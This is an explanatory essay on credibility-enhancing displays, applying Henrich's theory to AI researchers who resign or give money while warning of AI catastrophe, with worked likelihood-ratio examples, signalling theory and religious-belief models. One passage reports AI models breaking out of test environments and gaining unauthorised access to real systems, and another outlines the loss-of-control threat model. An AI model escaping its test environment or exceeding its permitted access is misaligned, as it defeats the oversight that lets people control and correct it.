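# Credibility-enhancing displays and the AI researchers who act on their warnings

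## The theory in brief and the researchers it is applied to

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs and practices spread as people learn them from one another. One of its central questions is how learners decide whom to believe. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an answer in *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, a paper he first circulated in 2007, and illustrated it with mushrooms. Suppose someone announces that blue mushrooms are safe to eat. The listener has never tried one, and a mistake could be fatal. The speaker loses nothing by making the claim, even if it is false. But a speaker who believes it expects a meal from eating a blue mushroom, while one who doubts it expects to be poisoned, so the listener does well to wait and see whether the speaker eats one.

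Henrich called acts like this credibility-enhancing displays, or CREDs. They fit the belief a person professes, and someone who believed otherwise would be unlikely to perform them. The person whose belief others may adopt is called the advocate. Scholars have used the idea mainly to explain religious commitment. It also bears on a small group of AI researchers who say that AI could cause a catastrophe and who, since 2023, have left their jobs, redirected their research or given away money. Like the man with the mushrooms, they want other people to accept a claim that those people can't easily check.

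### Learning from what others say and do

Cultural learning means acquiring beliefs and skills from other people, through teaching, imitation or conversation, rather than working them out alone. Most of what anybody knows comes this way. The psychological study *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* points out that some knowledge, such as which berries are safe, is dangerous to gather first-hand, and some, such as history, is impossible to gather that way.

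People learn selectively because believing everyone would lead them to harm. *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, a study of survey data from many countries, lists three influences on what they learn. The first is content, since emotionally striking ideas and slightly counterintuitive ones spread well. The second is who holds the belief, since people tend to copy those who are successful, respected, similar to themselves or related to them, as well as whatever they see often. The third is the credibility-enhancing display, through which even an obscure person with a dull message can be convincing if they act on it.

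Henrich's explanation for why displays matter starts with language. An animal or person who learns only by watching is fairly hard to mislead, because the demonstrator has to do the thing being taught. To teach a rival to eat poisonous mushrooms, for example, the demonstrator would have to eat them too. Speech made deception easier because people could state beliefs they did not hold, such as telling a rival that poisonous mushrooms were safe without eating any themselves. Henrich argued that learners who checked words against deeds would have been harder to exploit, and that natural selection would therefore have favoured checking.

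People seem to trust readily when little is at stake and become warier when much is, especially if the speaker might gain by deceiving them, according to *In Trust We Trust*, a philosophical paper on when it is reasonable to rely on what others say. Both conditions hold for warnings about AI, since the stakes are extremely high and many of the people issuing the warnings own shares in AI companies.

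People sometimes lie, but they also honestly repeat things they have never had to rely on. A villager may say that blue mushrooms are safe because an aunt always said so, and still hesitate to eat one. The villager has little commitment to the belief, meaning little readiness to act on it. A listener wants to know about a speaker's commitment as well as their honesty, and the speaker's actions can be evidence of both. *Explaining costly religious practices*, which compares Henrich's theory with rival accounts of ritual, says that a person who holds a belief has better reason to engage in the related practice, and that a person who engages in the practice can assert the belief more credibly. Another of the paper's examples is the belief that an area is good for hunting, which goes with hunting there.

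A listener who sees the speaker eat the mushroom forms a second-order belief, a belief about somebody else's belief. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, in *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods*, define it as "what I believe about what you believe", and they treat the shaping of such beliefs as the core of the theory. Here the second-order belief is that she really thinks the mushroom is safe. The display changes the listener's belief about the mushroom only by changing this belief about her.

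### The risk claim

The AI researchers want others to believe the risk claim, which is that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, resigned and made the claim to a very large audience on the social platform X. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), agreed with him the same night. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements.

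Experts who worry about such an outcome usually describe two routes to it. People could use very powerful AI to make weapons, such as engineered diseases, or they could lose control of the AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. Some of the experts surveyed for the report find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

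Outsiders, people who do not work in AI and were not already convinced of the risk, can see some of the evidence. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their AI models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A journalist or a legislator can establish that this happened. Concluding that AI could end humanity takes a further argument about systems that do not exist yet, and outsiders have little basis for judging that argument.

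There is also no agreed figure for the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected estimates of p(doom), the field's term for a person's own estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, considers such an event "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to found modern AI, has put it at 10% to 20%, but has also said that anybody offering such a number is making "a wild guess". The people quoted also mean different events, since some count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

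Surveys narrow the range without settling the matter:

| Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
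| 3,718 AI researchers in over 90 countries | "What worries you most about AI?" | About 3% named existential risk |

The first row comes from a survey that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, the second from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the third from Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Karanam sees her result as a correction to headlines about extinction. The results conflict less than they seem to, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more day to day about misuse or misinformation. But they show that the claim "AI researchers believe it could kill us all" is true only of some researchers, or true of many only in the sense that they would not rule it out.

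*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, and colleagues, argues that an unlikely harm can be just as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. A legislator who believed a 5% estimate of the chance of human extinction would therefore have reason to act on it, but it is hard for the legislator to know whether to believe it. Axios urged readers to take the insiders seriously because they see AI systems that the public has not seen, but conceded that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

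Critics suspect AI companies of using the warnings to exaggerate the power of their products, in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour established firms. This is much like the mushroom listener's suspicion, because the words are easy to say and the speaker may profit from them. Coxon evidently expected it, since he wrote in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt."

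### What the researchers did

Three kinds of act might set a researcher apart from someone who only talks: resigning, changing what they work on, and giving away money. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Several better-known researchers had left Google, OpenAI or Anthropic with similar warnings since Hinton left Google in 2023. Bengio, whose earlier work helped to make today's AI possible, now works on designs for AI that would predict and explain without acting on goals of its own. In January 2026, Fore (2026) reported that Amodei and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

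The pledge also shows why it matters which belief an act matches. Amodei said he worried about a concentration of wealth that would "break society", so the gift fits a belief about inequality, but it is poor evidence that the founders fear extinction. Gifts to AI safety research fit that fear better. However, TNW, a technology news site, observed that this money comes from the same handful of AI companies whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budget. A donor may therefore be giving away a fortune that grew because AI advanced.

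Shares also affect how much an employee gives up by resigning. AI companies commonly pay their staff partly in equity, or shares in the company, which they promise at hiring but hand over only after the employee has stayed for a set time. Vesting is the point at which the shares become the employee's own. Someone who resigns the day before vesting loses shares they would have kept by resigning two days later, so two people can make the same announcement and give up very different amounts of money.

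Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before their shares vest, so he left before receiving his. Researchers who had resigned over safety before him, particularly at Google, had worked there for years and had presumably received theirs. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which usually lets employees sell their shares.

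Giving up the shares cost Coxon money, which is the usual reason people find a resignation impressive. It also removed a motive for exaggeration, as Coxon himself stressed: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This partly answers the critics who call the warnings hype, but Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. He could still benefit if frightening talk about AI raises the value of AI companies in general.

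An open letter published in July 2026 urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at the leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Far more people signed the letter than have resigned, and many signatories were more senior than Coxon. By the theory's logic, though, signing is closer to stating a belief than to acting on it, because it took no sacrifice comparable to resigning.

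### Sincerity and truth

A researcher's resignation raises two questions: does it show outsiders that the researcher believes the risk claim, and does it make them believe it too?

A speaker who sincerely believes the blue mushrooms are safe is probably right, having probably eaten them before, and the listener can check the next morning whether the speaker is ill. Observers of a resignation have no such check, since Coxon's departure would have looked the same whether the true chance of catastrophe was one in two or one in ten thousand, provided he believed it was high.

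An informant can lie or be honestly mistaken, and a display guards mainly against lying. If the advocate is sincere, the reliability of the warning depends on how well they can judge the matter, and outsiders have some reason for caution here. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. This weakness may apply less to Coxon or Hubinger, who worked inside a company that emphasizes safety, than to the field at large. Unfamiliarity with the arguments might lead an expert to dismiss a real danger as easily as to fear an unreal one.

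Much of the public argument in September 2026 concerned the first question. Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what AI developers believe: "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Hubinger's reply also began by confirming what he and his colleagues "earnestly believe". Both men gave readers second-order beliefs, and a reader could accept both statements and still think the builders of AI were wrong.

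Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread as it did partly because voters were already angry about data centres, and partly because a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. Someone influenced by that anger or repetition might come to fear AI without considering Coxon's sincerity or his unvested shares.

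## What makes an act a credibility-enhancing display

Henrich's 2009 definition requires that the act fit the professed belief and that someone who believed otherwise be unlikely to perform it. An act can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose a man says that blue mushrooms are safe and then eats a slice of bread. That is consistent with his claim, but people who think the mushrooms are deadly eat bread too, so it doesn't help anyone judge whether he means it. Suppose instead that he paints his front door blue. Few people who feared the mushrooms would do that, but few who trusted them would either. The professed belief has to give him a reason for the act, and other beliefs must rarely give people a reason for it.

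Henrich added two qualifications. The first is that a display need not be costly. The man who trusts blue mushrooms loses nothing by eating one. The paper's title mentions costly displays because Henrich wanted to explain extravagant ones, such as ritual mutilation, animal sacrifice and martyrdom. The subtitle of the 2007 version calls credibility-enhancing displays "inferentially potent displays", a clumsy phrase but a better description, because it refers to how much an observer can infer from the act.

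His other qualification is that an act is weak evidence of belief when people do it to avoid punishment. If a village drives out people who miss ceremonies, a villager who attends every one may be devout or may just want to stay.

### Measuring how revealing an act is

Henrich's conditions leave open how unlikely is unlikely enough. Probability theory has a measure for this, the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a researcher sincerely believes the risk claim, and the evidence is something she does:

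likelihood ratio = P(act, if she is sincere) ÷ P(act, if she is not sincere)

An act is diagnostic when an advocate who holds the belief is much more likely to do it than one who doesn't. The ratio of these two probabilities is then well above 1. An act with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the observer's confidence that the advocate holds the belief. The observer converts their starting confidence into odds and multiplies the odds by the ratio. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

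The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher at an AI company says in public that AI could cause human extinction, and an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that she means it. She then resigns shortly before vesting and gives up a large block of shares. The outsider assumes that 5% of researchers who sincerely hold the belief would do this, and that 0.5% of those who only profess it would leave at such a bad time for some other reason, such as a quarrel with a manager.

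The ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.005, or 10. A confidence of 60% corresponds to odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 15 to 1, and 15 ÷ 16 is about 94%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 researchers who make the statement, 600 are sincere, and 30 of those resign early. Of the 400 who are not sincere, 2 resign early. So 30 of the 32 who resign early are sincere.

The 94% is a second-order belief, and nothing in the calculation bears on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

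The resignation is strong evidence of sincerity, even though 95% of sincere researchers would never resign, because insincere researchers resign far less often. Staying in the job is only very weak evidence of insincerity. With the same numbers, 570 sincere and 398 insincere researchers stay, so seeing a researcher stay should lower an outsider's confidence in that researcher's sincerity only from 60% to 59%.

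The answer depends heavily on what the outsider assumes about people who don't hold the belief:

| Invented case | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in sincerity, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People seldom leave before vesting without a strong conviction | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 94% |
| People often leave before vesting for ordinary reasons | 0.05 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 79% |
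| The company is closing the team and nearly everybody goes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 60% |

The outsider's conclusion also depends on how likely they thought it was that the researcher was sincere before she acted. Someone who gave her only a 10% chance of being sincere would end at about 53% after the same resignation and the same ratio of 10. So two reasonable people can agree about how revealing an act is and still disagree about whether she meant it.

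These probabilities are the outsider's own estimates, so they depend on what the outsider knows. A journalist who has never heard of vesting sees a person leaving a job after a few months, which is common. The journalist has much better evidence after learning what the person gave up. In the mushroom case, everybody in the village already knows what happens to people who eat poison. An AI researcher usually has to explain the sacrifice before anyone can be impressed by it, and the explanation is only a claim until somebody checks it.

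Whether an act meets Henrich's second condition also depends on which other beliefs the observer has in mind. A researcher might quit and give up her shares because she thinks the chance of extinction is 30%, because she thinks it is 2% and finds that intolerable, or because she expects AI to throw millions out of work. Her resignation is therefore fairly good evidence that she is worried about AI, but it may be about as likely under one of these worries as another. To find out which worry she has, the outsider must go back to what she says, and the resignation gives some reason to trust her answer.

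When the ratio falls below 1, the act counts against the advocate. Scholars call such an act a credibility-undermining display, or CRUD, meaning one that a believer would be unlikely to perform. Suppose the man who praises blue mushrooms refuses one when a neighbour offers it. If, to use invented figures again, 10% of people who trusted the mushrooms would refuse, perhaps because they had just eaten, and 80% of people who feared them would, the ratio is one eighth. An observer who was 60% sure that the man trusted the mushrooms would drop to about 16%.

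Pressure to perform an act weakens it as a display. If an AI company requires its staff to sign a statement of concern about extinction, and 98% of the sincere and 95% of the insincere sign, then sincere researchers are only about 1.03 times as likely to sign as insincere ones, and an outsider learns almost nothing from a signature. Pressure against an act makes it more revealing. If the company threatens to sue anybody who speaks about the danger, insincere researchers have even less reason to speak, so a researcher who does speak is more likely to be sincere.

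### Costly signals

People often treat Henrich's idea as a version of costly signaling, an earlier theory from economics and biology. A costly signal is an act that reveals a hidden quality because the act is harder for those who lack that quality. The economist Michael Spence worked out an influential form of the theory in 1973 for job applicants. Every applicant will promise to work hard, so an employer learns nothing from the promise. But a lazy person would find it much harder to finish a difficult degree while holding down a full-time job, so an employer can rely on that as evidence that an applicant works hard.

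The theory explains why the signal stays reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job is worth 100 to any applicant, and that the degree takes effort equivalent to 60 for a diligent person and 130 for a lazy one. The diligent applicant gains 40 by taking the degree and the lazy one would lose 30, so only diligent people take it. Signalling theorists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which the two types behave differently and neither would gain by changing. If the degree became easier and the lazy applicant's figure fell to 80, everybody would take it and employers could learn nothing from it. They might still require it, because nobody without a degree would be left to hire. That state is a pooling equilibrium, and it shows how a demanding practice can continue after it stops being useful as evidence.

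Church collections show how Henrich's idea differs from signalling theory. In many churches, worshippers put money in the collection plate while the rest of the congregation watches. A signalling theorist might explain the gift as evidence of commitment to the community. Other worshippers see who gives generously and later reward them with help, trust or status. Those rewards aren't worth the money to someone who plans to leave after a year, so the gifts identify people worth cooperating with. In Henrich's explanation, worshippers who watch the gift conclude that the giver must really believe God rewards the pious. They become readier to believe it themselves, and once they do, they have a reason to give.

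In both accounts, watchers learn something about the giver. In the signalling account they use it to decide how to treat the giver, and in Henrich's they use it to decide whether to adopt the giver's belief. Only Henrich's account requires beliefs. Signalling could work in a church where nobody believed in God, as long as the plate kept freeloaders away. It also applies to animals, since a peahen can choose a mate by his tail without holding any opinion about him.

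Signalling theorists take the number of believers as given and explain how other people can identify them despite the temptation to fake belief. Henrich instead assumes that people trust those who act on their words, and uses this to explain how the number of believers grows. His assumption is very plausible for claims about mushrooms and crops, where someone who trusted hypocrites would soon go hungry or fall ill. It is less secure for beliefs that nobody can easily check. But people may well carry the habit of trusting this way over to such beliefs, since nothing there would teach them to drop it.

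Henrich's main objection to explaining religious ritual as costly signalling was that the ritual would have to cost unbelievers much more than believers, and it usually doesn't. A family that sacrifices a goat loses a goat whatever it believes. This is a fair objection to the simplest signalling models, but theorists answer that a signal can stay honest when the costs are equal, provided the benefits differ. Suppose a religious society imposes an initiation that costs everyone 50, and membership is worth 80 to someone who intends to stay for life and 30 to someone who will soon leave. Only the first kind of person joins. A signal may even be free for honest people. A gang tattoo does a loyal member almost no harm, but a member who tried to join a rival gang could be killed for it, so disloyal people avoid getting one.

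An AI researcher who quits before her shares vest loses the same number of shares whether or not she is sincere, but what she gets in return differs. If she is sincere, she gets out of work that she thinks endangers everybody, and she may hope that others will follow. If she isn't, those rewards mean little to her. A credibility-enhancing display need not involve a loss, but the displays open to AI researchers often do, so observers have to work out what would make the loss worthwhile.

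Henrich also objected that signalling by itself doesn't change how many believers there are, because it only helps people find them. This objection still holds, since the theorists who have built models in which the number of trustworthy people changes over time have to add that change separately. His objection that nobody had shown how signalling could solve cooperation problems among more than two people has weakened, since modellers have begun to show how signals can help larger groups cooperate.

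Both accounts may be true of the same act, and researchers have seldom collected evidence that could distinguish them. A test of signalling would have to show that the act goes with some quality that makes the person a better partner, and how the act would harm or benefit someone who lacked that quality. Zoologists have tested this in birds by attaching long tail feathers to short-tailed males and watching how they fared, but nobody can run such an experiment with resignations. But the two theories predict different responses from the audience. Signalling is enough to explain why outsiders would admire a researcher who resigned, offer her work and trust her with other things. Henrich's theory is needed only if some of them move towards her view of AI.

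### Statements against interest

Some claims are persuasive even when the speaker doesn't act on them. One kind is a statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if others accepted it, such as a landlord saying that rents are too high or a surgeon saying that most patients don't need the operation. Listeners find these claims persuasive because the speaker has no obvious self-serving reason to make them.

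Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) had people read arguments for giving courts either more or less power, attributed to either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, as criminals presumably would, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Readers had no reason to like the criminal or consider him an expert on justice, so the most likely explanation is that he was arguing against his own interest.

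Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners infer about such speakers. Wood describes their design in her master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978). Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. In every version, a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned about the lawyer's past, which linked him either to industry or to environmental groups. Some learned about his audience, which consisted either of company workers or of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

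A lawyer with an environmental past may have a one-sided view, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. A lawyer speaking to environmentalists may be telling them what they want to hear, which the researchers called a reporting bias. The speech was less persuasive when listeners had reason to suspect either bias. The lawyer who came from industry and defended the river was more persuasive than the lifelong environmentalist, and the one who defended it in front of company workers was more persuasive than the one who spoke to environmentalists.

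The listeners thought the lawyer who pleased his audience was insincere. They thought the lifelong environmentalist was sincere but still discounted what he said, because they believed his past had distorted his view of the facts. Giving up shares addresses a reporting bias but not a knowledge bias. An outsider may accept that a researcher is perfectly honest and still think that years among people who talk about AI catastrophe have warped her judgement.

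Wood ran another experiment for the thesis, in which 288 women studying psychology read two interviews with a fictional student called Jim H. In the first, he was strongly for or against unlimited freedom of speech, though a control group learned nothing about his views. In the second, he argued either mildly or firmly against the reader's own opinion on restricting pornography on campus. Beforehand, a separate group of 79 used a 15-point scale to rate how likely he was to take each position. They gave about 12 to the position that matched his views on free speech and about 4 to the opposite position.

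When Jim took the unexpected position, readers thought factual evidence had influenced him more, and they rated him less biased and more objective. They found him equally sincere in every version, which again shows that trusting a speaker's honesty is different from trusting the speaker's judgement. Across all the versions, the less biased he seemed, the further readers moved towards his view.

Wood's evidence on whether the unexpected position was more persuasive overall is poor. The difference was only marginally significant, and she writes in the results that it favored the expected position but in the discussion that it favored the unexpected one, which she presents as a replication. The second version fits her other measures. She also notes that earlier experimenters had not always found the effect, possibly because some had failed to give their subjects clear expectations about the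 speaker.

Readers who were given the unexpected position remembered fewer of Jim's arguments. Wood suggests that pornography on campus was not very important to them, so they paid less attention to his reasons once they had decided he was unbiased. In an earlier study of topics that mattered more to students, including their job prospects, listeners remembered the arguments better when the speaker took an unexpected position. An outsider who cares little about AI may therefore be impressed by who is giving a warning but remember little of the argument for it.

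Like a credibility-enhancing display, a statement against interest is unlikely to come from someone who doesn't believe it, so the likelihood ratio applies to both. But listeners trust the display because the advocate's conduct fits the belief, and they trust the statement because the claim is not one they would expect from someone with the speaker's interests or background. The harm also comes at different times. A landlord who says that rents are too high suffers only if people listen and rents fall. A researcher who resigns before vesting loses her shares that day, even if nobody hears about it.

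Listeners also have to agree on where the speaker's interest lies. The criminal's interest was clear in the 1966 experiment, but listeners often disagree about the speaker's interest when the subject is AI, because critics hear the companies' warnings as hype.

### Sacrifice that reveals nothing about the belief

Not every sacrifice lends weight to what a person says. Suppose that the man with the blue mushrooms, instead of eating one, holds his hand over a candle until it blisters. The flame burns him just as badly whether the mushrooms are safe or poisonous, and his opinion of them gives him no reason to burn himself. An observer learns that he can bear pain, and perhaps that he badly wants people to listen. He might want that because he is sincere or because he wants to sell the mushrooms.

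A worshipper who pierces his flesh because he believes his god demands it has a reason for the pain that an unbeliever lacks, so the ordeal can be a credibility-enhancing display of faith in that god. The scars would be irrelevant if he gave his views on the safety of mushrooms. Suffering makes an act more revealing only so far as it deters people who do not hold the belief in question.

An AI researcher who ran across a desert to draw attention to the risk of human extinction would be like the man with the candle. The run might win her an audience, but it should barely change how sure an outsider is of her sincerity, because people also run across deserts for charity, sport and publicity. Resigning is much more closely connected to the belief, because anyone who thought their work might help kill everyone would have a reason to stop.

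### Three hard cases

An act that requires little sacrifice can reveal more about a person's beliefs than one that requires a lot. A doctor who tells parents that a new vaccine is safe might have her own children vaccinated with it, which takes half an hour. If 90% of doctors who believed in the vaccine would do this, and 5% of doctors who secretly doubted it would, the ratio is 18. That would raise an observer's confidence that she believes the vaccine is safe from 60% to about 96%. The ratio in the invented resignation is only 10, even though the researcher gives up a fortune.

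Few acts of this kind are available to a researcher who warns that AI could cause human extinction. The doctor can act on her belief within her own family because the vaccine will affect her children in particular. Extinction would affect everybody alike, and no private precaution would help much. A researcher could stop paying into a pension because she doesn't expect to need it, which requires little sacrifice and gives observers some evidence of what she believes. But a colleague who expected AI to make everyone rich might do the same. The act shows that she expects AI to change the world completely, but not whether she welcomes that change.

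A costly act is weak evidence of belief when it has another obvious motive. Suppose the researcher who quits before vesting joins a rival company the following week, at twice the salary and with a larger grant of shares. Her loss was real, but plenty of people with no fear of AI would make the same move. If 5% of sincere researchers and 4% of insincere ones would do so, the ratio is 1.25, and the outsider's confidence rises only from 60% to 65%.

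The psychologist Harold Kelley described this kind of reasoning in the early 1970s, and Wood used it to explain her results. People give less weight to one cause of an action when they can see another plausible cause, which Kelley called discounting. They give more weight to a cause when the action happened despite something that should have prevented it, which he called augmentation. People would therefore give less weight to a researcher's convictions as the cause of a resignation when they can see the new salary, and more weight when the researcher leaves with no job at all.

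But another motive does not cancel the evidence entirely. A sincere researcher also needs an income, so earning one does not count against her. The outsider has to ask how many people without the belief would have done the same for the other motive alone. If the new job pays much less than the old one, the answer may be very few. The same reasoning applies to a donor who gets a tax deduction, since the deduction returns only part of the gift.

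The most awkward case is an act staged to persuade. Henrich described it using a distinction from the study of animal communication. A cue is an act that informs an observer though it was not performed for that purpose, as when a man eats a mushroom because he is hungry and his neighbour learns from it. Once learners habitually watch what others do, people who want to influence them have a reason to perform deeds for the audience, and the cue becomes a signal.

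An act meant to persuade can still be evidence of belief. If the man eats the mushroom in public to win people over, a poisonous mushroom will still make him ill, so he would have to be sure it was safe, or remarkably reckless. Biologists make a similar point about a stag's roar, which depends on the size of his body, so a small stag can't roar like a large one. A staged display is weaker evidence when a doubter could perform it at little risk. The man might, for example, have dyed a harmless mushroom blue or taken an antidote beforehand.

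A researcher's resignation is more likely to mislead because of its rewards than because of a trick. Resigning in front of a large audience may bring followers, invitations and a book contract that leaving quietly would not. As those rewards grow, more people who don't hold the belief will be willing to resign, and the likelihood ratio shrinks. If everyone who left an AI company announced a fear of catastrophe because audiences expected it, the announcement would be as uninformative as a degree that every applicant has. But someone who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would also want people to know, so publicity alone is very weak evidence either way.

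Observers might therefore sensibly prefer acts that the advocate did not mean them to see, but advocates can exploit that preference too. According to a psychology textbook published by Macmillan, advertisers have long written commercials as private conversations that the viewer seems to overhear, because people trust a message more if it doesn't appear to be aimed at them. Agencies also pay writers to pose online as delighted customers, and some of the writers add typing errors to look like ordinary people. These errors require no sacrifice, so a reader who knows about the practice can't infer much from them. A researcher who gives up shares loses them even if she planned the announcement for weeks, so an outsider who can confirm how much they were worth still has some evidence that she means what she says.

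## Religious belief: the original model and its tests

Many Christians know more about Zeus than about some of the saints their own church honours, but they don't pray to him. Will Gervais and Henrich called this the Zeus problem in a 2010 paper. Henrich had developed the theory of credibility-enhancing displays largely to explain why people commit to some gods and ignore others they know just as well.

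Psychologists of religion already had a good account of why people remember gods, summarised in *The Evolution of Religion* (Atran and Henrich, 2010). People readily suspect that somebody is behind an unexplained noise or misfortune. They also remember stories better when a few details break their ordinary expectations, as with a ghost that thinks and feels like a person but walks through walls. Folktales with two or three such details have spread more widely than tales with fewer or more. But these features only make a character memorable, and don't explain why people believe in gods and not in Mickey Mouse, who has them too.

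A child in a Catholic village sees adults kneel, fast and give away money for their god, but never sees anyone do any of this for Zeus. On this account, the child learns which god the adults take seriously by watching what they do.

It is less obvious why children should learn about gods in a way that makes sense for learning about food. Atran and Henrich answer with another case of poisonous plants. Some foragers process certain plants laboriously, without knowing that this removes toxins. The unprocessed plants taste fine and do little harm for months or years, so anyone who relied on their own experience would skip the work and eventually fall ill. Natural selection could therefore favour people who sometimes trust custom over experience. Children do seem to have this tendency. They copy even the plainly useless steps of a task they watch someone perform, while chimpanzees leave some of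 those steps out. This explanation is plausible, but copying a pointless step is quite different from worshipping a god.

### How Henrich's model works

Henrich turned the argument into a mathematical model to find out whether a costly practice and the belief behind it could keep each other going. Each person in the model either holds a belief, θ (theta), or doesn't, and either performs a practice, x, or doesn't. The belief might be that a god rewards anyone who sacrifices a goat, and the practice would be the sacrifice. In each round people choose somebody to learn from, and may take over that person's belief, practice or both. Five quantities govern what they take over:

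| Symbol | What it stands for | Value in Henrich's example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of the practice. People who pay it look less successful, so others learn from them less often | 0.2 |
| b | Content bias: the extra appeal of the practice to someone who holds the belief | 0.4 |
| ψ (psi) | Credibility that a believer gains by performing the practice | 0.1 |
| δ (delta) | Credibility that an unbeliever gains by not performing it | 0.05 |
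| σ (sigma) | General scepticism: reluctance to take over anybody's belief | Cancels out |

The least obvious of these is δ. A neighbour who says the god doesn't exist, and keeps his goats instead of sacrificing them, is also acting on his words, so learners find him more credible too.

From here on, θ and x stand for the shares of the population that believe and practise. The model's recursions are the rules for working out the next round's shares from this round's. In simplified form, they treat belief and practice as independent of each other within the population and leave out a scaling factor that affects only the speed of change:

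next x = x + x(1 − x)(bθ − c)

next θ = θ + θ(1 − θ)[ψ(1 − c)x − δ(1 − x)]

The terms x(1 − x) and θ(1 − θ) are zero when everybody is alike, because then nobody has anything different to learn. In the rule for x, belief draws people into the practice (bθ) and the cost puts them off (c), so the practice spreads when the share of believers is above c/b.

In the rule for θ, people who practise make the belief more credible, and people who don't practise make disbelief more credible. The factor (1 − c) is there because learners turn to practitioners a little less often. The belief spreads when ψ(1 − c)x is larger than δ(1 − x), which rearranges to x > 1/((ψ/δ)(1 − c) + 1). Scepticism appears in neither rule because learners apply it equally to both sides.

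With Henrich's numbers, c/b is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5, so the practice spreads as long as more than half the population believes. The other threshold is 1 ÷ (2 × 0.8 + 1), or 0.385, so the belief spreads as long as more than 38.5% of people practise. If both shares start above their thresholds, they grow until everyone believes and practises. If both start below, they shrink to nothing. In the remaining cases the outcome depends on which share moves faster. The starting points in this table are invented, and the outcomes follow from the two rules:

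| Believe at the start | Practise at the start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | Both shares rise until everyone believes and practises |
| 90% | 20% | Belief slips a little while the practice spreads quickly past 38.5%, and then both spread to everyone |
| 60% | 20% | The practice spreads slowly, belief falls below half before the practice reaches 30%, and both die out |
| 40% | 30% | Both shares fall until nobody believes or practises |

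Two populations with identical psychology can end up devout or nonreligious depending on where they started. This helps with the Zeus problem, since once worshippers have stopped sacrificing to a god, they are hard to win back, however good the stories are.

In this model, a higher cost makes it harder for a religion to spread. If c rises to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the practice spreads only if 75% of people believe, and the belief spreads only if almost 42% practise. A greater sacrifice may make the believer more credible, which raises ψ and lowers the 42% threshold. But ψ doesn't affect the 75% threshold, which only a larger b can lower. A larger b means the belief gives people more reason to perform the practice, as when a god promises more.

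The model assumes that many people perform the practice and that anybody who sees it can take it up. Learners judge the person they observe, so a practice that only one person in a thousand performs would hardly affect anyone. Some displays don't fit these equations, such as an AI researcher's resignation, which outsiders can't copy because they never had the job. The psychology behind the model might still apply to such displays.

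### The evidence Henrich started from

Henrich relied at first on research that others had done for other reasons. In a 1975 experiment by Harper and Sanders, a stranger offered young children an unfamiliar food. About 25% of the children tasted it when the stranger only presented it as something to eat, and about 75% did when the stranger also ate some. But as with the mushroom, the child could see whether the food harmed the stranger, whereas watching somebody pray gives no comparable information about God.

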